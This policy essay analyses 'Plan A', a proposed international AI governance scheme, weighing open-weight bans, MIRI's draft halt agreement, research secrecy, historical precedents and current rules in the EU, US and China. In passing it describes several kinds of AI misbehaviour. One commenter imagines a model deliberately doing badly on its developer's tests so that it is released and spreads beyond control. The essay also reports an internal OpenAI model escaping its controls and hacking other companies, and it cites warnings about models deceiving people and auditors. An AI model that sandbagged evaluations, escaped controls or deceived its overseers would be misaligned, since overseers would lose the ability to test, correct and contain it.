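### Does Plan A need the ban?

One of Plan A's authors told a critic who had complained about privacy that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and would still be better than the alternatives people had proposed.

A commenter objected that without the ban he would expect terrorists to engineer pandemics. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, and added that "maybe that's OK". In the scenario, the world strengthens its defences in the early 2030s, and the author thought those defences might prevent the worst outcomes until a boom in robotics made people safer still.

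This is a surprisingly large concession, but it fits the rest of the plan. Plan A tries to prevent an uncontrolled superintelligence mainly by controlling chips and slowing down algorithms, and both would continue if companies could release their weights. The plan would lose most of its protection against small groups and some of its protection against states. Whether that is tolerable depends on how good the defences are by the time dangerous models arrive, and those defences exist only in a scenario.

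One of the critic's opponents commented that open models will probably disappear even without Plan A, because governments will clamp down on misuse and companies will find it unprofitable to give the models away. The critic agrees that people probably won't still be running competitive open models at home when AI begins rapidly improving itself. But he expects governments to ban them much too early, and says he sees no reason to stop opposing a bad policy just because it is likely.

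### Milder rules

A government could wait to ban further open releases until an open model has done some harm. *Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends this to people who worry about AI, partly to save their political influence for other issues. It argues that voters hate preparing for disasters but react fiercely after the first small one. AI will make terrorists twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and among the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism, the median death toll is zero. The first AI-assisted attack would therefore probably be small, and governments would panic before a much larger one. Closed models are about six months ahead, which would give some extra warning.

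The essay acknowledges that attacks may be too rare for this to work. If AI's help to a bioterrorist doubles every four months, it takes nine doublings, or three years, to go from making an attack twice as deadly to making it a thousand times as deadly. The chance of seeing no serious attempt in that time is about 5% if there is one a year on average, and 55% if there is one every five years. In the second case, the first warning could be a very large attack. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The essay predicts that hacking will provide an earlier warning, which seems likely, though a wave of hacking might lead only to rules about hacking.

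A late ban also leaves the model that caused the disaster in circulation. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake" for much the same reason.

Another option is a capability threshold, which would allow open weights up to some level of danger. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* puts the threshold surprisingly high. It argues that release probably becomes harmful once a model can speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, or can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. It makes the same claim less confidently about models that significantly accelerate biological weapons research. Below those levels, it argues, the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths it would cause, although it calls those deaths "a large tax in blood" and rules out campaigning for the releases.

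The essay's reasoning is that AI systems have roughly a 30% chance of taking over, and that open weights help outside researchers prevent this. With 8 billion people alive, 100,000 deaths is one person in 80,000, so a year of open release would on average save more lives than it took if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 80,000. This is a low threshold, but no one can detect an effect that small or be sure of its direction, and the essay itself says that open models may also help outsiders make AI more capable in general.

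The essay adds that open weights would be substantially less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Plan A would provide better access, since anyone could buy time on the research campuses. So under Plan A, the same reasoning gives much weaker support for releases that lead to deaths, and might even favour the ban.

It is also hard to measure whether a model exceeds a threshold. A test shows what a model can do with today's methods, so it will underestimate a model that people can improve later. Governments could instead set the threshold by training compute, which is harder to misjudge, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. After five years of threefold annual progress, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would permit models that would take 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations to train with today's methods.

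Özcan and colleagues propose testing models before release and releasing them in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Developers would bear the burden of proof. In July 2025 there was no common standard, so one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous. Meta, for example, had released its most capable open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. An agreement could set a common standard and require precautions, such as filtering virology out of the training data. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that this filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be.

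One commenter on that essay thinks the most likely way for open weights to cause extinction is that a dangerous model deliberately does badly on its developer's tests so that the developer will release it, and it then spreads beyond anyone's control. Public research would help a little, because outside groups could test Larch 2 on the campus before anyone decided whether to release it.

Delayed release would keep Larch 2's weights locked for a fixed period and then publish them. This suits the university laboratory, which cares more about having a permanent copy than about having the newest model. If a gang with 100 chips could train its own Larch 2 after 4.4 years, a delay of about four years would give defenders nearly as much protection as a ten-year delay, and would burden the laboratory for less time.

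The right delay would change with the speed of progress, so an agreement might review it every year instead of fixing it in the treaty. A release after the delay would still give a covert project any of Larch 2's private training data that the weights contain. Testing would have to happen at the end of the delay, using the methods available then, because four years of published research could have made Larch 2 more dangerous than it was when its company finished training it.

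## Should dangerous research be kept secret or banned instead?

Under Plan A, Larch 2's company could keep improving its methods, within limits, as long as it published them. Some critics would rather ban that research. Others would allow a little of it but make sharing the results a crime.

The most detailed plan for halting work toward superintelligence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted it in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. The team argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems. The United States and China would run the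 agreement together, and each could veto the other's proposals.

### How large a model could anyone train?

The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The last column of this table gives the time that 16 H100 chips would need at full speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone may do it without asking | Up to 7 days |
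| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years |
| Retraining an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned | More than 10 weeks |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Larch 2 would take 10²⁶, a hundred times the maximum. The MIRI team chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The agreement allows exceptions, even above the maximum, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

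A company that wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show inspectors all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The company could use only methods from a list that both governments had already approved, so a rival would presumably learn little from them.

The agreement would require only groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in monitored facilities. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Someone secretly using 16 chips would need two years to reach the training limit for a new model, which is a serious obstacle. But they could exceed the limit on retraining in about ten weeks, so the agreement is much weaker against people who upgrade an open model they have already downloaded.

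Better algorithms would soon make the limits useless. If they cut the computing power needed for training by two-thirds each year, as the MIRI team assumes, then by the end of the fifth year the same 16 chips could train a model as good as Larch 2 in about ten months. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. The team doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to do so, so it wants to restrict research as well as training.

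### What would become illegal to study?

Restricted research would include any training improvement that made general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also include training methods designed to work outside monitored data centres, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them. An international body would sort this research into two categories. "Controlled" research could continue if governments monitored it. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or otherwise help with "banned" research.

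Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general. It may be hard to tell which work meets that condition. Suppose a hospital's engineers find a way to train an X-ray-reading program with a tenth of the usual data, and the same method would work for chatbots. Their discovery would be restricted, even though they were doing medical research. The MIRI team expects accidental discoveries like this, and each government would have to set up a secure system for reporting and containing them.

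The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by two of MIRI's leaders, has a broader version. Its *Article VIII* restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, while the November draft restricts such research only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. The broader rule protects better against a new kind of AI that needs few chips, but it would arguably also cover a student writing a program that plans bus routes using fixed rules.

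### How could inspectors detect an idea?

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work on something close to it. Governments would track those people's jobs and, under *Article IX* on the book's website, their whereabouts too. Auditors from both countries would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies. If inspectors found a model trained with a method that wasn't on the approved list, that would be evidence of illegal research.

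How practical this is depends on how many people need watching. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Officials could interview all 5,000 once a year by seeing 20 people each working day. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing all of them yearly would take 280 interviews a day. Millions more know the basics, far too many to interview.

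People can also lie in interviews, so the agreement relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would cancel any contract that forbids them from reporting a violation and offer them and their families asylum abroad.

The MIRI team thinks a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, though perhaps not a few researchers with ordinary computers. But after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it secretly kept developing them for about two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. That treaty had no inspections, though, while MIRI's agreement would have many. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from defectors, which supports the offer of asylum.

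However, the draft has a gap that would let either the United States or China block an inspection of itself. A government that suspects a secret site in another country can request an inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. But the agreement's Executive Council must approve the inspection unanimously, and those two countries are its first members. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies and satellites, but the country that requested it would have no right to enter the site.

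### What would a halt cost?

The MIRI team concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and lists the main drawbacks of its proposal. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information. AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse their power to monitor computers and track researchers, although the team thinks the present course is worse in this respect because it could let ten or fewer people control a superintelligence.

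Some companies hope that new AI systems will solve the safety problem, and a halt would prevent anyone from building them. The team replies that the early systems may be too weak to solve it and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

The plan also relies on an assumption that may be out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing systems didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that they now can. If so, inspectors would also have to find out what people were asking existing models to do, which the MIRI team says would be more invasive. A halt that began now would then need some of the conversation monitoring that worries Plan A's critics.

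### Secrecy without a full halt

The critic who wants criminal penalties for publishing AI research would prefer a complete halt, but would accept secrecy until a halt is politically possible. Under this proposal, researchers would also need a security clearance to learn about advanced AI.

He expects two benefits. If somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, fewer people would learn of it. Research would also slow down, because researchers who couldn't read about a rival's discovery would have to repeat the work or do without the result. He thinks most of the benefit would come from this slowdown.

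Secrecy could help as much by slowing research as by reducing leaks. In the earlier example, algorithms became three times more efficient each year, and a covert project with access to 47% of this progress became 13 times more efficient over five years. If secrecy slowed yearly improvement from three times to two, the covert project would become only about five times more efficient. But Plan A would try to slow research directly. If it published everything and held improvement to 1.5 times a year, the covert project would become about four times more efficient. Secrecy therefore looks much better than openness if direct limits fail, but only slightly better or even worse if they work.

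The critic accepts that if Washington and Beijing had officials in each other's laboratories, each government could secretly use a new method. Even if only those two governments had an extremely efficient recipe for superintelligence, he would put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. He wants secrecy because it would delay the recipe's discovery, and he hopes something will save us in the meantime, though he can't say what.

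One of Plan A's authors objects that restricting what researchers can say to each other would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. The critic replies that people who still aren't worried after 20 years of evidence won't be persuaded by more research. That may be true of some people, but even an expert who is already worried needs evidence to judge a safety case, which is usually about details such as whether one AI system can catch another's sabotage. The dispute over how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI shows how little outsiders can conclude when companies withhold such evidence.

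The most secretive version is algorithmic security, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes as "handing off trust" to the auditors inside a sealed site. The site could perhaps send out one signal a month, either "continue" or "stop", which is far too little information to contain an algorithm. Outsiders would learn that the auditors were alarmed but not why, and they couldn't tell whether a "continue" came from careful auditors or deceived ones.

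### Can secrecy wait until later?

While governments are unsure how dangerous a method is, they have a good reason to keep it secret, because they can publish it later but can't withdraw it once it is published.

In an example from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from relatively little data. Because all research is public, companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic debate begins about whether to allow it. Even if the two governments ban the method, a covert project can still use the published research. Under MIRI's agreement, the company would have broken the law by looking for the method, and would have had to report an accidental discovery privately.

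However, secret decisions by officials can also be irreversible. If a small group accepts a faulty safety case and the company loses control of Larch 2, publishing the evidence afterwards won't help. The advantage of delaying publication therefore applies mainly to training methods. Under an agreement, test results and accident reports could be published immediately, while auditors checked each new training method before its release.

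Briefly delaying publication of every method would do little against a covert project, because much of the research would leak during the delay. If 47% of progress leaked immediately and another 20% reached the project through publication one year late, the covert project in the example would become about 32 times more efficient in five years, compared with 40 times without the delay. The delay would be much more valuable if it gave auditors time to find one exceptionally dangerous method and prevent its publication.

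### The atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The US government hid the project's existence, the bombs' designs, and the methods for producing their uranium and plutonium. Many workers knew only what they needed for their own jobs, and people who disclosed secrets could go to prison for up to ten years.

Spies nevertheless passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The second copy reassured Soviet scientists that the first wasn't an American trick, which mattered because they had reason to fear execution if their first test failed.

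The Americans also disclosed a good deal deliberately. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, they released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. They thought that citizens of a democracy should know about nuclear weapons, and that the Soviets could easily learn most of its contents anyway. The report also showed former staff what they were allowed to discuss. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

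The Smyth Report left out important details, much as auditors' reports would under filtered transparency. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve, and stolen documents filled some of the gaps. Anyone who judges a redacted report only by what it contains may therefore greatly underestimate how useful it is to a government with spies.

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. The essay concludes that spying probably saved the Soviets time, but that they could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Even a small time saving may have been strategically important. In the earlier example, the ban on open weights would also delay a small group by a few years, so secrecy that eventually fails may still be worth having.

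The theft weakened controls on materials too. The Americans and British had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and a uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive to make from the ore the Soviets could still get. But that ore was good enough for producing plutonium, and the Soviets learned from the stolen design how to use plutonium in a bomb. A leaked algorithm could likewise weaken controls on chips if it allowed developers to use older or fewer chips.

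Nuclear secrets were easier to define than AI secrets are. An official could recognize a bomb design, and anyone who obtained one still needed large factories. A better training method may look like ordinary mathematics, and the people who know it often leave for rival companies. One commenter points out that scientists can still study new lasers that might one day make uranium easy to enrich, and that authorities would probably intervene only if someone tried to build an enrichment system. So even nuclear rules seem to apply mostly to the last steps, and in AI the last step could be one more training run.

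Some AI knowledge may be harder to steal, though. The essay argues that spies can't easily copy a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. And if progress comes mainly from training larger models, a stolen idea will be of little use without the chips to train them.

### Codes

In 1954 the United States classified cryptography, the science of secret codes, as a munition, so people needed a licence to export it. Governments also hid their own discoveries. By 1974, mathematicians working for British intelligence had invented the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. American academics reinvented these methods and began publishing them in 1976. The British government didn't reveal its own work until 1997, so secrecy can last long after it stops being useful.

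The export rules didn't stop the published methods from spreading either. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program on the internet, and campaigners printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. In 1993 the government proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted people's calls and messages but let the police decrypt them with a court order. Privacy groups and technology companies objected, and the government gave up on it in 1996.

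Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that his source code was speech, which the US constitution protects. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the constitution protects source code, in a case about a law professor's right to publish encryption programs.

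Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this law is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the courts could decide. A ban on publishing AI methods would therefore face a serious legal challenge in the United States, with an uncertain outcome.

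The restrictions also did lasting harm. They required American companies to sell weakened encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

This history suggests that one country can't keep useful mathematics to itself for long. But the United States was acting largely alone, while MIRI's agreement would have China enforce the same ban. Encryption also runs on any computer, so the government couldn't rely on scarce hardware to limit its spread. The public gained a great deal from strong encryption, since online banking and shopping depend on it. If a new AI method could cause a catastrophe, delaying it by a few years would be worth far more than delaying encryption was.

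### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The leader of the Dutch team had already described the general result at a conference in September.

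In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Officials looked for a way to send the full papers only to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for the same mutations in wild birds, but couldn't find a practical one. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised versions. It supported one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6, and the journals had published both by the end of June. The US government suspended funding for such experiments from 2014 to 2017.

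The case supports MIRI's position more than it supports secrecy. Officials tried to hide the details after the scientists had finished the work, but failed within months. Stopping the experiments was easier. However, nobody is known to have used the published papers to start an epidemic, so the critics may have exaggerated the danger, or the work may be too difficult for most people to repeat.

AI researchers would find a voluntary pause much harder to arrange. Only a few laboratories could do the flu experiments, and many of them depended on government money. Thousands of people can work on AI training methods, and private companies pay them a great deal to do it. They can also post a paper online without going through a journal, so an advisory board might learn of a dangerous method only after it was public.

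### Getting rid of the chips

If secrets tend to leak, governments could instead take away the hardware that makes them dangerous. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, proposes removing advanced AI chips and closing the factories that make them. It argues that this would spare us from choosing between governments that spy on everyone and terrorists armed with biological weapons.

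The chip supply chain has a few obvious bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and the essay puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and those machines need lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments could buy out these companies and pay a generous price for any chips handed in. They would also have to watch former employees in case some started again in secret. According to the essay, ordinary consumers would lose little apart from AI itself, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

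The MIRI team considered this option and decided against it. The team agrees that a government that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its chip industry, which would give other countries plenty of time to stop it, whereas a government that still had chips could start training almost at once. But the team thinks inspectors can track chips and check how people use them, so it isn't clear that the extra time is worth losing the benefits of chips. If tracking proved impossible, the team would consider a ban on making new AI chips.

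There are less drastic ways to control hardware. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of ordinary consumer chips seemed likely to about double, Plan A's designers might cap it or have companies redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. One commenter on a related debate suggests that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only approved software, as iPhones and games consoles already do. Another replies that people who don't like a phone's rules can still buy an unrestricted computer, and that a legal requirement would affect far more people than nuclear inspections do.

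Destroying most of the world's chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable. In the earlier Plan A example, 100,000 hidden chips would be only a thousandth as many as the open researchers had. If governments had destroyed every chip they could find, the owner of those 100,000 might have the most powerful computing system in the world, and could use every algorithm published before the factories closed.

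## What do governments require now, and what would they accept?

No major AI power requires companies to publish their algorithms or forbids them to release the weights of an advanced model. Plan A would require the former and forbid the latter. At the end of 2026, Larch 2's company would face different rules, depending on where it does business, about what it must disclose, to whom, and whether it may publish the weights.

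### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep a technical file on the model's architecture, training methods and the compute used. Regulators can ask for the file but must protect any trade secrets in it. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data.

A developer who publishes a model's weights under a free licence, with information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to keep the file. But this exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Training Larch 2 took ten times that many. Its company could release the weights after testing the model for serious dangers and reducing them, and would have to report serious incidents.

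Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. The company can switch Larch 2 off if it hosts the model, but once people have downloaded copies, it can only stop handing out new ones.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply with its AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because nobody can monitor an open model afterward. The Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, and the same exemption would leave a large gap in an international agreement.

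### The United States

Federal law requires very little. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act to collect information privately from leading developers, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting rule that it never finished. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of high-risk models before release. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police".

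US federal policy favours releasing weights. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan endorses open models. Earlier that year, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most capable models' weights. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, go further by requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Larch 2 would be right at that threshold. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

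The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that these plans must cover models used only inside a company but needn't specifically address AI systems doing AI research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had escaped its controls and hacked other companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer about automated research.

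Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, unprompted, showed that it could substantially speed up AI research. Under either bill, the government would learn about the danger while Larch 2's algorithms stayed secret.

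### China

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Under Article 19, regulators can make a company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, but must keep trade secrets confidential. Chinese regulators can already demand more about algorithms than California's can. But the measures cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt research that hasn't reached it, so they would exempt almost any covert project.

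The measures mostly concern content, but officials have begun to look at the risks particular to open models. In an opinion article for The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report that China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A think tank close to the government also tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

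China may restrict its open models for other reasons. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford, mentions media reports that limits on foreign access could be coming. It isn't clear whether Beijing is worried about dangerous AI or about giving away valuable know-how. If Beijing is worried about know-how, it might welcome Plan A's ban on open weights but strongly dislike publishing the research.

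Here is what Larch 2's lawyers might report:

| Rules | What the public gets | What the government gets | May the company release the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Summary of training data | Technical file on request; incident reports | Yes, after testing and reducing risks |
| US federal | Whatever companies volunteer | Results of voluntary tests | Yes |
| California and New York | Risk plans, with redactions | Reports of serious incidents | Yes |
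| China | Names of registered services | Explanation of data and algorithms on request | Yes |
| Plan A | Nearly all algorithms and code | The same, and monitoring of chips | No |

### A smaller step

The Institute for Progress proposes something much closer to present law in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It wants companies to publish measurements of how far AI has taken over their research. These would include how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people, how often a person checks the work, and how much better the internal models are than the public ones. It would also like a breakdown of each company's progress into gains from more compute, better data and better algorithms.

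The company that developed Larch 2 might report, for example, that AI agents designed 40% of its experiments and that better algorithms accounted for half of the model's improvement. A rival would learn that the algorithms were worth copying, but would still have to find them.

The institute thinks the leading companies in both countries already know most of the general science, so publishing it wouldn't change who is ahead. But it thinks breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about may have to stay secret. Plan A would make those breakthroughs public almost immediately.

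It also proposes that these measurements be voluntary. Congress would require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave, and would protect whistleblowers. This is politically realistic, but the company with the most alarming figures would have the most reason not to publish them. Even Anthropic, which had invited METR in, redacted most of METR's best evidence.

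The institute would use the US–China dialogue on AI to draft shared guidelines for automated research and to discuss which inspection technologies each side could tolerate. American and Chinese companies set a partial precedent in Seoul in 2024, when both signed voluntary safety commitments. In September 2026, according to Axios, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Such talks could prepare for an agreement, but they don't oblige anyone to publish an algorithm or secure a model's weights.

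### What would the United States give up?

Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The cost of equipment isn't the main obstacle, since the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

The secrets are worth far more. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts opposition from much of the executive branch and from the leading companies, especially those whose main advantage is their algorithms. A company with plenty of chips and mediocre algorithms might feel differently, since it would get its rivals' best work for free.

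The ban on open weights would have different opponents. Nvidia led a public letter in support of open-weight models. It sells chips to almost everyone, so it would lose little if its customers had to share their algorithms. But it could lose many customers if only approved data centres could run new models. An agreement that combined publication with the ban would have to overcome both groups.

There is more support for slowing down. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their letter did not specify how to do this, and many signatories might object to publishing their employers' research.

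American policy currently aims to increase the country's AI lead over China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has access to about ten times as much AI compute as China and that its models are about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, combined with better defences against distillation and theft, might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. Officials who believe this would see Plan A as giving up sixteen months of extra lead as well as most of the existing eight.

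That may exaggerate the loss. The institute attributes the eight months mainly to compute, and argues that policy can control chips much more durably than algorithms or data. If so, the United States could publish its algorithms and still keep most of its advantage. But Plan A would also expose those chips to China. *Introducing Plan A* explains that both countries would move nearly all their chips to licensed sites and let each other's auditors in.

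### Would China join?

China's best reason to join an agreement is fear of losing a race to superintelligence. In the Plan A scenario, the United States has a clear lead in 2029 and enough extra compute to keep extending it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says that Chinese leaders who lost the race would risk their power or even their lives.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that being eight months behind in AI would frighten China into one of the most invasive agreements in history. China is a confident rising power, ahead in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. Even if the gap would be fatal, Chinese leaders might not realise it in time.

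One of Plan A's authors accepted that this would weaken China's motive to make a deal. He added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one, because the country falling behind usually has more to gain. That is fair, but both countries must be willing to sign at the same time. The best time may be when each thinks it could lose, and that period could be brief.

Another commenter complains that the scenario treats "China" as one person. The scenario gives the American president, Congress and the companies their own interests, but doesn't do the same for the Communist Party's leaders. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich could still leave those leaders with less power over them. Publication would make this worse for the leaders, because the records that let foreigners check Chinese companies would also let Chinese citizens see what their government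 had asked the companies to do.

Some influential Chinese scientists take the danger seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI campaigns for a halt and naturally collected encouraging examples. They show that the Chinese government could call on respected experts if it wanted an agreement, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it wants one.

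Open models may be an easier subject to start with. Loke and Casper note that both governments want their open-model industries to flourish and would suffer from a public backlash after a disaster. The reported agenda for the two presidents' 2026 Beijing summit included misuse of open-source tools by terrorists and criminals. Loke and Casper suggest a working group of experts to develop common standards for high-risk open models. Either country can download and test the other's open models, so checking compliance would take very little trust.

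This is an advantage over inspecting data centres, but the check comes too late. By the time American experts can download a Chinese model and find that it breaks the standard, so can everyone else. To prevent that, the two countries would have to test each other's models before release, which brings back the problem of access to secrets.

China would also lose something by giving up open weights altogether, because its officials value open models as a way to modernise industry and soften the effect of American chip controls. Chinese companies' models account for 41% of model downloads from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

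### Countries that depend on open models

Countries without leading AI companies have even more reason to object. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but the United States didn't sign.

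Suppose a health ministry in Kenya has built a service for rural clinics on a downloaded Chinese model. Under Plan A it could keep that model, but it could use a better one only through a foreign host. The published research would be little help unless Kenya had enough chips to use it. If the United States and China later fell out with Kenya, or shut down each other's data centres, the ministry would have only what it had already downloaded.

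Kenya might not have much say in the terms either. Rodriguez and Cox describe an agreement among countries that control major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain. Kenya belongs to an international network of government AI institutes that works on testing and measurement, but the network can't bind the United States or China.

Some smaller countries have more leverage. American and Chinese companies both use large data centres abroad, and the Institute for Progress warns that inspectors can't ignore them. A country that hosts one could demand guaranteed access to the best models in return for cooperating. Countries with no data centres could still refuse to enforce the ban, and one country that let companies publish weights from its territory would be enough to supply the world. The agreement would probably have to offer these countries something, such as cheap hosted access that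 no single government could cut off.

### An argument in 2031

The Plan A scenario illustrates in detail how governments would use what they find out about each other, through a dispute over continual learning, or AI that learns on the job. A Chinese company's early results could be extremely profitable. But safety cases in the scenario rely on testing a model before people use it, and the tests would mean much less if the model could learn something dangerous afterwards.

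Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators and independent assessors want it banned. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too, and leaves the details to the regulators.

Without publication, the Americans might not have known about the research until the company had a finished product, and Chinese scientists who shared their worries couldn't have spoken up. But both governments have read the same results and still disagree, because they differ over how much danger the profits are worth. More data might narrow the disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve it if China's regulators would accept a 1% chance of disaster and America's wouldn't.

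In real disputes, it may be less clear what the argument is about than it is in the scenario. One commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset it used to make its chatbot more pleasant. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, though its test scores haven't changed, and complain that the paper is too general for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. The American officials who have to investigate are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a data centre that is harming fish.

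### Who decides?

In the scenario, governments end up banning the practices that most countries consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic says this leaves out half of what an international agreement is supposed to do, which is to replace some of the bargaining with procedures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can take a dispute to a panel instead of letting the stronger country decide it. The critic suspects that Plan A has no equivalent because none would work: any procedure that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

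One author replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better idea. He thinks that even a loose arrangement, in which countries can see each other's research and handle disputes case by case, would be a significant improvement on the current situation. The critic answered that this looseness would discourage governments from signing.

The trade example supports both of them. The organisation's procedures settled hundreds of disputes, but in 2019 its appeals body lost the judges it needed because the United States had blocked new appointments. A procedure can't do much once a powerful member stops supporting it.

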